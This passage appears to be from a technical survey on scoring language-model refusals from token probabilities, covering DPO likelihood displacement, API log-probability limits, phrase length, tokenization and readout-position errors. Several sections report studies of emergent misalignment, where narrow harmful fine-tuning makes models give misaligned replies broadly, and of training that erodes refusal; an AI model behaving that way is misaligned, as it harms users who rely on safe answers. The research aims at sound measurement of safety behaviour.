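A good refusal score would predict part of this result. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher margins, and their estimated margins after the change are still positive, so both models should still tend to refuse. Foo and Lee also suggest this explanation but warn that the starting margins and the changes came from separate runs. The fourth column is therefore only a rough guide.

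The starting margin cannot explain why fewer of Voxtral's refusals than Qwen's became harmful answers, because Voxtral's estimated margin is lower. The outcome also counts only harmful answers, so a reply that begins "Sure" and then gives harmless advice would lower the margin without counting. Foo and Lee checked the word lists against actual replies only for Qwen, so the lists may fit Voxtral's openers less well.

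### How a margin can rise while both sides fall

A margin measures a ratio, so it can rise even when both probabilities fall. For prompt A, comparing only "I can't", at 0.30, with "Sure", at 0.05, gives a margin of ln 6 = 1.79. If further training reduces the two probabilities to 0.06 and 0.002, the margin rises to ln 30 = 3.40, even though the model has become much less likely to write either phrase.

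The two phrases have lost a total probability of 0.288, which must go to other openers. If it all goes to "I'm sorry", the model's refusal rate rises from 70% to about 75%. If it all goes to "Here", the refusal rate falls to 46%. The margin is 3.40 in both cases.

Researchers met this problem while training models on human preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example has a prompt, a preferred reply y⁺ and a dispreferred reply y⁻. DPO minimizes

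loss = −log σ(β[M − M₀]), where M = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x).

M₀ is the same margin in a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training signal. The loss falls whenever M rises, even if both replies become less likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred reply's probability. To study it in a simple setting, they trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token replies. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

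| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" | "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" | "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" | "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" | "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |

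Razin and colleagues call the change benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good. The first row is an example, and also a case of surface-form competition, since the probability moved from "Yes" to " yes". They call the change catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse replies, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit measures how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on a pair pushes the state along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors. Suppose, to simplify, that each vector is one number showing how affirmative the token is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training pushes the state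 towards affirmative words. A small push changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in proportion to 1, −1 and −2. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse. They sampled two replies to each harmful prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose replies were least alike, measured from the model's internal states, prevented this drop.

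This is a general warning about margins rather than a direct test of refusal scores, because the training margin usually compared two refusals, whereas a two-set margin compares refusal with compliance. Larger sets reduce the risk because, when a set contains both "I can't" and "I'm sorry", probability that moves from one to the other stays in the set.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports one test in which ordinary DPO on the small model Pythia-410M raised the margin by 14.45. The log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of the dispreferred replies fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's own most likely replies rose by 5.85. This fits a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) that probability can shift to a third reply that was already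 likely.

Mouiche and Bahi then weakened the push against dispreferred replies that were already very unlikely. The margin rose by only 8.5 to 8.9, but the preferred replies became more likely. A larger margin was therefore a poor sign of better training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also shows that many of the chosen replies in a set of about 93,000 summary comparisons became much less likely after a single pass through the data.

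Researchers still disagree about the causes. Besides similar replies, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including limited model capacity and earlier training. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), much of the lost probability comes from sharp drops on a few tokens. Whatever the cause, a researcher comparing a model's margin before and after training can detect the problem by also recording P(R), P(C) and U.

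### When an interface returns only the top few probabilities

A researcher who runs an open model can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces, where they return log-probabilities at all, usually return only the most likely tokens, so some members of R and C may be missing. Suppose the returned tokens have a total probability of T and the least likely of them has probability m. Each missing token can have a probability of at most m, and all the missing tokens together have 1 − T. If n members of R are missing, then

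P_listed(R) ≤ P(R) ≤ P_listed(R) + min(n × m, 1 − T),

where P_listed(R) is the total for the members that the interface returned. The same limits apply to C.

For prompt A, suppose the interface returns only the top three tokens: "I" at 0.55, "Sorry" at 0.10 and "Here" at 0.10. "As" and "Sure" are missing, and each has a probability of at most 0.10. P(R) therefore lies between 0.65 and 0.75, and P(C) between 0.10 and 0.20. The margin lies between ln(0.65 / 0.20) = 1.18 and ln(0.75 / 0.10) = 2.01, and its true value is 1.54.

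If every compliance token is missing, the margin has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.999, the least likely returned token has 0.000001, and both "Sure" and "Here" are missing. Their combined probability is at most 0.000002, so the margin is at least 13.1. That is enough to predict a refusal, but not to measure whether an intervention has reduced the margin from 20 to 15. The log-odds score is easier to compute in this case because it doesn't need the probabilities of the compliance tokens. For prompts the model almost always answers, the refusal tokens may be missing instead, leaving only an upper limit on P(R).

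According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the interface returns at most 20 tokens per position and may return fewer. It provides log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and their alternatives at each position, so a researcher can compute the probability of "I can't" only if the model writes "I" first.

Many newer OpenAI models provide even less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before replying, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so first-token scores are unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a score read with reasoning turned off may not describe how those models behave with it on.

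Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. LangChain, which makes software for connecting to such services, gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives for Google's models. But a user on Google's developer forum wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another user reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface had no fields for requesting them. These are users' accounts, so a researcher should send a test request to the exact model and interface before planning a study that needs log-probabilities.

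## Phrases of several tokens and correction for length

Scoring a whole phrase instead of its first token distinguishes "I can't" from "I'd be happy to". But phrases can overlap and differ in length, which makes their probabilities harder to add or compare.

### What a longer phrase gains and loses

Every reply that begins with "I can't" also begins with "I", so lengthening a phrase can lower its coverage but never raise it. Lengthening a phrase usually raises its purity. The purity of "I" is the average purity of its continuations, weighted by how often each follows "I", so some continuations must be purer than "I" unless all are equally pure. The table shows the effect on the two invented prompts, A and B.

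| Scored openers | A: score | A: purity | A: coverage | B: score | B: purity | B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| "I can't" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "I can't", "I'm sorry", "Sorry", "As an AI" | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four phrases together give the true refusal rate for both prompts, which no set of first tokens could do. This works only because the example has no other ways to refuse.

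Real models have many more refusal phrases, as Howard and colleagues found when they built a list for each model. They collected openings of 4 to 12 tokens from refusals that a standard list had missed. They kept an opening only if it was common enough and at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals. This added 20 phrases for Gemma-4-E2B but only 2 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose finished list still missed a fifth of its refusals.

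Adding phrases would help some models more than others. Of the 127 refusals the list missed for Qwen3.8-27B, 52 opened with an explicit refusal in unlisted words, such as "No, I cannot". For Qwen2.5-7B, only 10 of 225 did, while 134 opened by deflecting the request and 72 by objecting to it. Deflections and objections are harder to list because many depend on the request or could also begin an ordinary answer.

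Coverage also depends on temperature. Howard and colleagues sampled replies to harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding. The share of sampled refusals that began with a listed phrase was 75.8% at temperature 1 and 51.1% at temperature 2.

### Where the refusal words fall

Qwen2.5-7B's usual opener, "I'm sorry, but I", is six tokens long: "I", "'m", "sorry", the comma, "but" and "I". The apology is at token 3, and the refusal starts at token 7. In 17 refusals that Howard and colleagues examined closely, token 7 was "cannot", "can" (from "can't") or "don" (from "don't").

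They show ten of these refusals in detail, five with "cannot", four with "can" and one with "don". The phrase "I'm sorry, but I" matches all ten, while "I'm sorry, but I cannot" matches only five. The longer phrase gains little purity if the model nearly always refuses after the shorter one. The researchers picked the ten to cover different kinds of harm, so the share with "cannot" may differ in a wider sample. Greedy decoding also shows only the most probable token, so "can" may have had almost the same probability where the model wrote "cannot".

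A researcher could add "I'm sorry, but I" to the prompt and read only the probabilities at token 7. This would measure how likely the model is to refuse *after* an apology, and that probability can be very high even when the request is for a cake recipe. If the apology has a probability of 0.001 and the probability of a refusing word at token 7 is 0.98, the chance of a refusal that starts this way is only 0.00098. A phrase score gives this lower figure because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens.

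No fixed phrase can match a refusal that starts with material specific to the request. Li and colleagues call such material an "explanatory preface" when it delays the first refusal marker. For example, a reply might begin "Forging a prescription puts the patient and the pharmacist at risk, so I can't help with it", where the refusal follows a clause that nobody would have put on a list of phrases.

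### The start of a reply and the whole reply

A phrase score gives the probability that a reply *begins* with the phrase. The probability that a phrase y is the *whole* reply to a prompt x includes one more factor, the chance that the model stops there:

P(reply is y) = P(reply begins with y) × P(stop | x, y).

In prompt A, "I'm sorry" has a probability of 0.25. If the model stops after those words once in a thousand times, the probability that they are the whole reply is 0.00025. Most refusals go on to mention the request or offer an alternative, so scoring whole replies would require an enormous list of strings, far longer than the list needed to score beginnings.

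The difference also determines which probabilities a researcher can add. Two different whole replies are mutually exclusive because a reply stops only once, but two beginnings can overlap. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot" also begins "I'm sorry", so adding the probabilities of those two beginnings would count it twice.

### Counting the same replies twice

Suppose that in prompt A, each of the four tokens after "I'm sorry" in "I'm sorry, but I cannot" has a probability of 0.98. The longer phrase then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.98⁴ = 0.23. Adding the probabilities of the two phrases gives 0.48, even though only 25% of replies begin with "I'm sorry".

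The error raises A's total refusal score from 0.70 to 0.93. A prompt that the model refuses 80% of the time, always with "I can't", would score 0.80 and wrongly rank below A. Adding a third phrase, "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with", would raise A's score to 1.15 if the phrase's last two tokens also had a probability of 0.98 each. A total above 1 is clearly a mistake, but a wrong total below 1 looks like an ordinary probability.

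The researcher can fix this by making sure that no phrase on the list begins with another. If "I'm sorry" always leads to a refusal, the researcher can drop every longer phrase that starts with it without losing any refusals. If it also begins other replies, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", the researcher can drop the short phrase and keep the longer ones, but will miss refusals that continue in ways not on the list.

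Howard and colleagues also removed longer phrases when a shorter one covered the same replies, to save space on a list limited to 64 learned phrases per model. Matching two phrases did no harm, since the researchers only needed to know whether a reply matched any phrase.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds the probabilities of the phrases in its list, which includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". The paper describes the phrases as refusal responses, which could mean whole replies, but its formula has no factor for the probability that the reply ends after the phrase. The formula therefore gives the probability that a reply begins with each phrase, and the sum counts a reply twice if it begins with the longer one.

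The researchers used this total to track refusal during safety training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. The total reached about 10% for normal prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, although the model still answered ordinary requests well.

Summing the probabilities of "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with" counts some refusals twice. This can at most double the contribution of "I'm not able", but the size of the error can change during training. Suppose "I'm not able" keeps a probability of 0.10 while the chance that "to provide you with" follows it rises from 10% to 90%. The total rises from 0.11 to 0.19 without any new refusals. Dropping the longer phrase would keep the total at 0.10.

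*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also treats the total as an indirect sign of how highly refusals rank among possible replies. Surface-form competition makes this unreliable, because a total of 10% could come from one phrase that is the most likely opener or from 20 phrases with 0.5% each, none of them near the top.

### Four ways to handle length

Each extra token multiplies a string's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer strings tend to be less likely. This puts long answers at a disadvantage in multiple-choice tests, so researchers often divide each answer's log-probability by its length. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model was most accurate on HellaSwag with this correction.

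Let L(y) be the raw log-probability of a string y with n tokens and b bytes. The mean log-probability is L(y) / n per token and L(y) / b per byte, where each unaccented English letter takes one byte. Researchers can also leave L(y) as it is and compare only strings of the same length.

Only the raw sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the string's probability. Raising e to the power of the mean log-probability per token gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which describes how predictable a typical token is.

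The table shows these measures for two phrases in prompt A. As before, "I'm sorry" has a probability of 0.25, and each of the six tokens added to it has a probability of 0.98.

| | "I'm sorry" | "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 9 |
| Bytes | 9 | 33 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Raw log-probability | −1.39 | −1.51 |
| Mean per token | −0.46 | −0.17 |
| Mean per byte | −0.15 | −0.05 |

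The longer phrase is less likely, but both of its means are higher because the six added tokens are easy to predict after "I'm sorry".

Dividing by length can reverse a comparison between refusal and compliance. Suppose that for another prompt the nine-token refusal again has a probability of 0.22, and the single token "Sure" has 0.35. The log-probability of "Sure" is −1.05, so the raw margin is −1.51 + 1.05 = −0.46, which correctly favours "Sure". The margin per token is −0.17 + 1.05 = 0.88, which favours the refusal. Dividing by bytes also favours the refusal.

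Correcting for length by tokens and by bytes can also rank two phrases in opposite orders. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, "I cannot" takes two tokens and "I can't" takes three, but "I cannot" has eight bytes and "I can't" has seven. If each phrase has a probability of 0.20, the mean log-probability per token is −0.80 for "I cannot" and −0.54 for "I can't", so "I can't" scores higher. The means per byte are −0.20 and −0.23, so "I cannot" scores higher.

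The mean per byte doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, which is an advantage when a researcher compares averages between models with different vocabularies. If both models score the same phrase, though, the researcher can compare the raw log-probabilities directly.

Matching lengths avoids the reversal, because dividing two numbers by the same length cannot change which is larger. But it restricts the choice of phrases. A researcher who needs a nine-token compliant opener has to replace "Sure" with a longer wording, which may be much rarer.

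### When normalization helps

Length normalization does not change the ranking of prompts when a researcher scores the same phrase on each one, because it divides every score by the same number. Testing normalization against decoded labels therefore requires strings of different lengths.

Length normalization gives the wrong answer when a researcher wants the combined probability of several phrases. In prompt A, "I can't" has a probability of 0.30 and "I'm sorry" has 0.25, and each takes three tokens. Exponentiating their mean log probabilities per token gives 0.67 and 0.63, which add up to 1.30, but the true total is 0.55. The researcher has to add the raw probabilities before taking the logarithm.

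Normalization is more useful for comparing how well a model predicts long passages of different lengths. A 300-token reply will usually have a much lower raw log-probability than a 50-token one, whatever the two replies mean. Dividing by length also prevents the longest replies from dominating an average over many prompts.

However, a mean over a long reply can hide a change in the probability of the word that matters. Suppose a 50-token refusal depends on "cannot", and training cuts the probability of that token from 0.90 to 0.01. If nothing else changes, the reply becomes 90 times less likely, but its mean log-probability per token falls by only 0.09. Raising the probability of each of the other 49 tokens by about 10% would cancel the fall.

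### Length-normalized and length-matched scores in practice

Two studies of emergent misalignment compared fixed-reply scores, which are based on the probability a model gives to text the researchers supply, with what the models wrote. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The studies did not test refusal scores, but those scores use the same method.

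Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each test prompt, they calculated the margin between a misaligned and an aligned reply, which is the difference in their mean log-probabilities per token. They warn that this margin does not directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned replies. To measure that, they sampled 16 replies to each of nine prompts and had a language model judge them.

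| Training data | Margin per token | Replies judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Finance | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The margin compares only two particular replies, each a tiny share of what the model could write, so a margin near zero does not imply even odds, even when it appears next to rates near 50%. A version trained on harmless medical advice had a margin of −0.151 on ten other prompts. Read as log-odds, that would mean 46% of replies were misaligned, but a separate test of 112 replies found none. The margin is also per token, so if both fixed replies were 100 tokens long, −0.151 would make the misaligned one about 3.6 million times less likely than the other.

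All of the fixed replies came from the version trained on harmful medical advice. This could also affect the margin, because that version may assign higher probability to its own wording.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used raw log-probabilities instead and paired each misaligned reply with an aligned one of matching length. Because these log-probabilities are summed over tokens and not divided by length, pairs of long replies can influence the average more than pairs of short ones. Haseeb and Tahir's average does not have this effect.

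Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad or harmless data from four domains and measured how much more likely a fixed set of misaligned replies became.

| Training data | Rise in log-probability of misaligned replies | Generated replies judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 128.2 | 26.9% |
| Harmless | 115.2 | 1.0% |

Harmless training raised the score almost as much as bad training did, but the model rarely wrote misaligned replies. A long, specific reply can become far more likely and still almost never occur. The aligned replies also became more likely, by 62 to 84 log units across the related experiments. Nadaf could not identify why, and notes that such changes can be unrelated to misalignment.

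Subtracting the aligned replies' score can reverse the result, so it does not resolve the problem. Nadaf compared joint training on four domains with merging four models, each trained on one domain. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned replies by 12.6 more than merging did, but it raised the full margin over aligned replies by 9.2 less.

The margin was also more sensitive than the judged replies. In another experiment, the first step of training on insecure code pushed the margin further towards misalignment than the first step of training on the same code presented as teaching material. After training, the judged rates of misalignment did not confirm this difference: they were 1.8 to 5.2% for the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% for the teaching version. Nadaf acknowledges that some of the paper's findings are based only on margins.

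A fixed refusal could become more likely during harmless training in the same way. A researcher who tracks its probability through training should therefore also train a comparison model on similar data without refusals and check both models' generated replies.

### Scoring short sampled continuations

Instead of choosing phrases in advance, a researcher can let the model produce them. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, sampled short continuations of each prompt, all with the same number of tokens, n. They used string patterns to give each continuation s a value f(s): 1 for refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the text was unclear. The score weights these values by the continuations' probabilities:

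score(x) = Σ p(s | x) × f(s), summed over the sampled continuations.

They preferred this to a single token partly because some refusals begin with "I'm happy to help". A classifier can catch these if the refusing words appear within the first n tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B's usual refusals, n must be at least 7 to include "cannot" and 8 to include all of "can't".

This method also avoids nested phrases. Neither of two different continuations of the same length can be the start of the other, so the researcher can add their probabilities, counting each distinct continuation once.

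The main problem is that the score omits the probability of continuations the researcher never samples. In prompt A, refusals have a probability of 0.70 and compliant replies have 0.30. If the researcher samples every continuation and classifies it correctly, the score is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If the sample misses the "other" compliant openers, which have a total probability of 0.15, the score rises to 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. In general, the error can be as large as the total probability of the missing continuations.

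Longer continuations make this worse. If a model had two equally likely choices at each of ten positions, it could write 1,024 different continuations. A sample of 100 would cover less than 10% of the probability, so the score would be below 0.10 even if every continuation were a refusal. Counting the refusals among the samples would work better, because the count doesn't shrink as the number of possible continuations grows.

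A score near zero is also ambiguous. The model may refuse about half the time, the classifier may have labeled most of the text unclear, or the sample may have covered little of the probability. Reporting separate probabilities for refusing, complying, unclear and unsampled continuations would distinguish these cases.

Howard and colleagues tested a related method that follows refusal phrases one token at a time, to preserve a model's greedy refusals when sampling at high temperatures. Their standard method stopped checking for a refusal as soon as the greedy reply departed from every listed phrase. The alternative version chose the most likely token that would continue a listed phrase and kept checking, provided that all such tokens had a total probability of at least 5%.

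For Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2, the alternative preserved 99.3% of greedy refusals on WildJailbreak, up from 98.5%. On JailbreakBench, both versions preserved every greedy refusal, but the share of replies that matched the test's intended behaviour fell from 89.4% to 84.0%. Raising the threshold from 5% to 20% increased that share to 88.5%.

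## Tokenization, spelling variants and where the score is read

A token-probability score depends on which tokens spell the opener and on the position at which the researcher reads their probabilities. A mistake in either rarely causes an error message, and the resulting score can look reasonable.

### How a tokenizer cuts an opener

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the tokenization method most current language models use. To build the vocabulary, an algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always produces the same tokens.

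Most tokenizers first split text at spaces and punctuation. This usually separates the end of a contraction from the word before it, which is why "I can't" is three tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and "I'm sorry" is three in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sorry" is a single token if the vocabulary contains it with a capital S. Otherwise the tokenizer splits it, perhaps into "S" and "orry", and a first-token score would then count every reply that starts with the token "S".

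The tokenizer's splits are hard to guess because it applies merges in the order it learned them instead of looking for the longest match. For example, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing".

The same word list can therefore give different token sets in different models. Foo and Lee used one list for all their audio models and looked up the token IDs separately for each vocabulary. Their list includes the fragment "Apolog", presumably to match "Apologies" and "Apologize". This works if the tokenizer splits those words after "Apolog". If it splits "Apologies" into "Ap" and "ologies", the first token is "Ap", which could also begin "Apply". If "Apologies" is a single token, "Apolog" does not match it.

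Their list also contains both "I" and "I'm", which start with the same token. Adding that token's probability twice could raise the log of the refusal total by up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Foo and Lee's formula avoids this by summing over a set of token IDs, in which each ID appears once.

### Spaces, capitals and apostrophes

"Sorry", "sorry" and "SORRY" normally have different tokens. So do "Sorry" with and without a space before it, because many vocabularies store the space as part of the word that follows. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, note that these tokenizers usually leave the space off the first word of a text. The first word of a chat reply normally has no space either, since it follows a line break. A first-token score therefore needs "Sorry" without the space, while a score for the phrase "I can't" needs "can" with it. Foo and Lee include both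 forms of every word, which does little harm because the wrong form usually adds little probability.

Straight and curly apostrophes are different characters, so *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses two token sequences for "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: 40, 649, 956 and 40, 649, 1431. Token 40 is "I", and 649 is "can" with its leading space. The last token is "t" with its apostrophe, which is straight in one sequence and curly in the other. The researchers don't specify which ID has the curly apostrophe, but decoding the two IDs would show this.

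The sequences differ only in their last token, so the probability of "I can't" in either spelling is

P("I can't") = P("I") × P("can" | "I") × [P(956 | "I can") + P(1431 | "I can")].

If a and b are the log-probabilities of the two complete sequences, a log-sum-exp gives the same total on the log scale:

log P("I can't") = log(e^a + e^b).

Suppose "I can't" has a probability of 0.30, with 0.18 on the straight apostrophe and 0.12 on the curly one. Then the log-probabilities a and b are −1.71 and −2.12, and their log-sum-exp is −1.20. Counting only the straight spelling makes the score 0.51 too low, and counting only the curly one makes it 0.92 too low. Averaging a and b gives −1.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.15, half the true value.

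The loss can also vary between prompts and so change their ranking. For example, a model might imitate the curly apostrophes in a prompt pasted from a word processor. If the straight form's share fell from 60% to 20% on such prompts, the loss would rise from 0.51 to ln 5 = 1.61. These prompts would score 1.10 lower than others with the same total probability of "I can't".

A token can also be the start of a longer word. In Pimentel and Meister's example, the probability of the token "mark" includes the probability of replies that continue with "er" to make "marker". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1. The same double counting occurs when a list contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with".

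Pimentel and Meister correct the error by multiplying the token's probability by the probability that the next token starts a new word or the text ends. They then divide by a similar probability for the position before the word. At the start of a reply, this divisor is the probability that the first token has no leading space, which should be close to 1. If the token "As" has a probability of 0.05 and a new word follows it 80% of the time, the word "As" has a probability of about 0.04. The remaining 0.01 or so belongs to longer words such as "Aspirin", if the tokenizer splits them after "As".

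The correction depends on what counts as the end of a word. If only a space does, the corrected probability of "I" excludes "I'm", so it misses every refusal that begins "I'm sorry". For a refusal score, an apostrophe should therefore also count as the end of a word. In Pimentel and Meister's tests, the correction slightly improved predictions of how long people take to read each word but did not change the conclusions of the earlier studies they repeated.

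### One string, several token sequences

Even with the spelling fixed, several token sequences can produce the same string. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can then be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. The tokenizer always picks the same one, which researchers call the canonical tokenization. The string's full probability is

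P(string) = Σ P(t), summed over every token sequence t that spells the string.

The number of token sequences that spell a text grows exponentially with its length, and Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for "Hello, world". But models are trained only on the canonical sequence, so they usually give the others very little probability.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that researchers should use the full sum over tokenizations. They trained English and German models on news and estimated the sum from 128 tokenizations of each document. Using the sum lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 0.3% on unseen English news, 0.9% on German web pages and up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts.

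Chirkova and colleagues extended the test to GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. Summing over the possible tokenizations of a text usually changed its log-probability by less than 0.5%. On Wikipedia, GPT-2 gave the canonical tokenization more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of word-like chunks, including "Many" and "are". It gave the canonical tokenization less than half of the probability for only 0.7% of chunks, such as "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine".

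English refusal openers use common words, so the other token sequences probably don't matter. If the canonical sequence has 99.9% of an opener's probability, ignoring the rest lowers the log-probability by 0.001, compared with 0.51 for the missing apostrophe in the example above. Summing over all the sequences may matter more in languages with less training data, where tokenizers often split words into more pieces. With BLOOM, it changed the log-probability by 1.3% for Basque and 1.0% for Urdu, but by only 0.1% for French.

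Small probabilities add up over a long text. Vieira and colleagues found that, in three Llama models, ruling out noncanonical sequences raised the log-probability of a text by 0.8 to 1.5 bits. This implies that 43 to 65% of texts sampled from those models without a prompt would contain a noncanonical sequence. So a whole reply could easily contain one, though a three-token opener rarely would.

A researcher can also score a noncanonical sequence by accident. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has a single token for "cannot" with a leading space, so scoring "can" and "not" as separate tokens would give a probability near zero even if the model were about to write "I cannot". Vieira and colleagues describe a round-trip test that catches this error by decoding the sequence into text, encoding the text again and checking that the tokens are the same.

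*Broken Tokens?* reports that models are robust to noncanonical tokenization in prompts on ordinary tasks, though *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this depends on the language. But a model may understand an unusual token sequence and still almost never generate it, so these results do not show that scoring such a sequence is safe.

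A researcher could also compute probabilities for characters instead of tokens, as in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), and then measure the chance that a reply begins with the letters of "Sorry", however the tokenizer splits them. This would also solve the problem with "Apolog". Straight and curly apostrophes would still need separate entries because they are different characters, and the letters "As" would still match "Aspirin".

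### The readout position

The probabilities for the start of a reply come from the last token of the formatted prompt, which Foo and Lee call the readout position. The table shows the end of the Llama-3.1 template that *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses, with positions counted backwards from the last token.

| Position | Token at this position | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Marker that ends the user's turn | Marker that opens a header |
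| −4 | Marker that opens a header | "assistant" |
| −3 | "assistant" | Marker that closes the header |
| −2 | Marker that closes the header | Two newlines |
| −1 | Two newlines, as one token | First token of the reply |

The last four tokens are the assistant header. If a script leaves out the header, or just its trailing newlines, the model puts most of the probability on the first missing token.

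Reading the score one position early can still produce a believable value. Suppose that at position −2, the two newlines have a probability of 0.9999, while the refusal openers total 0.000008 and the compliance openers total 0.000002. The two-set margin is ln 4 = 1.39, which looks like a moderate tendency to refuse, but it compares tokens that the model would almost never write at that point. The problem would show up in the unclaimed mass, which is 0.99999.

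A score read at the wrong position might still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the model has already processed the request. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, internal activations at position −5 in Llama-3.2-3B separated the two groups by about 2.4 standard deviations. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the researcher read the right position. Several studies deliberately take activations from position −5, but reusing that index for token probabilities would give the probability that "I" appears in place of the assistant header.

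When scoring a phrase, it is easy to read the token probabilities one position late. Suppose a researcher appends the three tokens of "I can't" to the prompt. The correct outputs are those after the last template token, after "I" and after "can", which are the fourth, third and second from the end. Taking the last three outputs instead measures the probability of "I" after "I", "can" after "I can" and "'t" after "I can't". If each of these probabilities is 0.0001, the phrase's log-probability is −27.6, whereas correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 give −1.31. The wrong value is close to the cut-offs near −28 in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, but the probabilities here are invented, so the match doesn't show that the paper contains this mistake.

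Adding the phrase as text can also move the readout position. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two newlines at the end of a text as one token, but as two tokens when "I" follows them. If a script measures the length of such a prompt first and then tokenizes the prompt and phrase together, its positions will be off by one. Llama's tokenizer splits text by different rules, so it may not have this problem. Appending the phrase's token IDs to the prompt's avoids the problem in any model and matches how the model generates a reply.

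Padding causes errors that depend on the prompt's length. To process several prompts at once, software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. A 20-token prompt gets 15 filler tokens if the longest prompt in its batch has 35. If the filler is on the right, the readout position is still 20, but a script that takes the last output will read position 35. That script scores only the longest prompts in each batch correctly. If harmful prompts in the test tend to be longer than harmless ones, the score could appear to detect refusal when it partly measures length. Putting the filler on the left makes the readout position last for every prompt, but the researcher also has to make the model ignore the filler.

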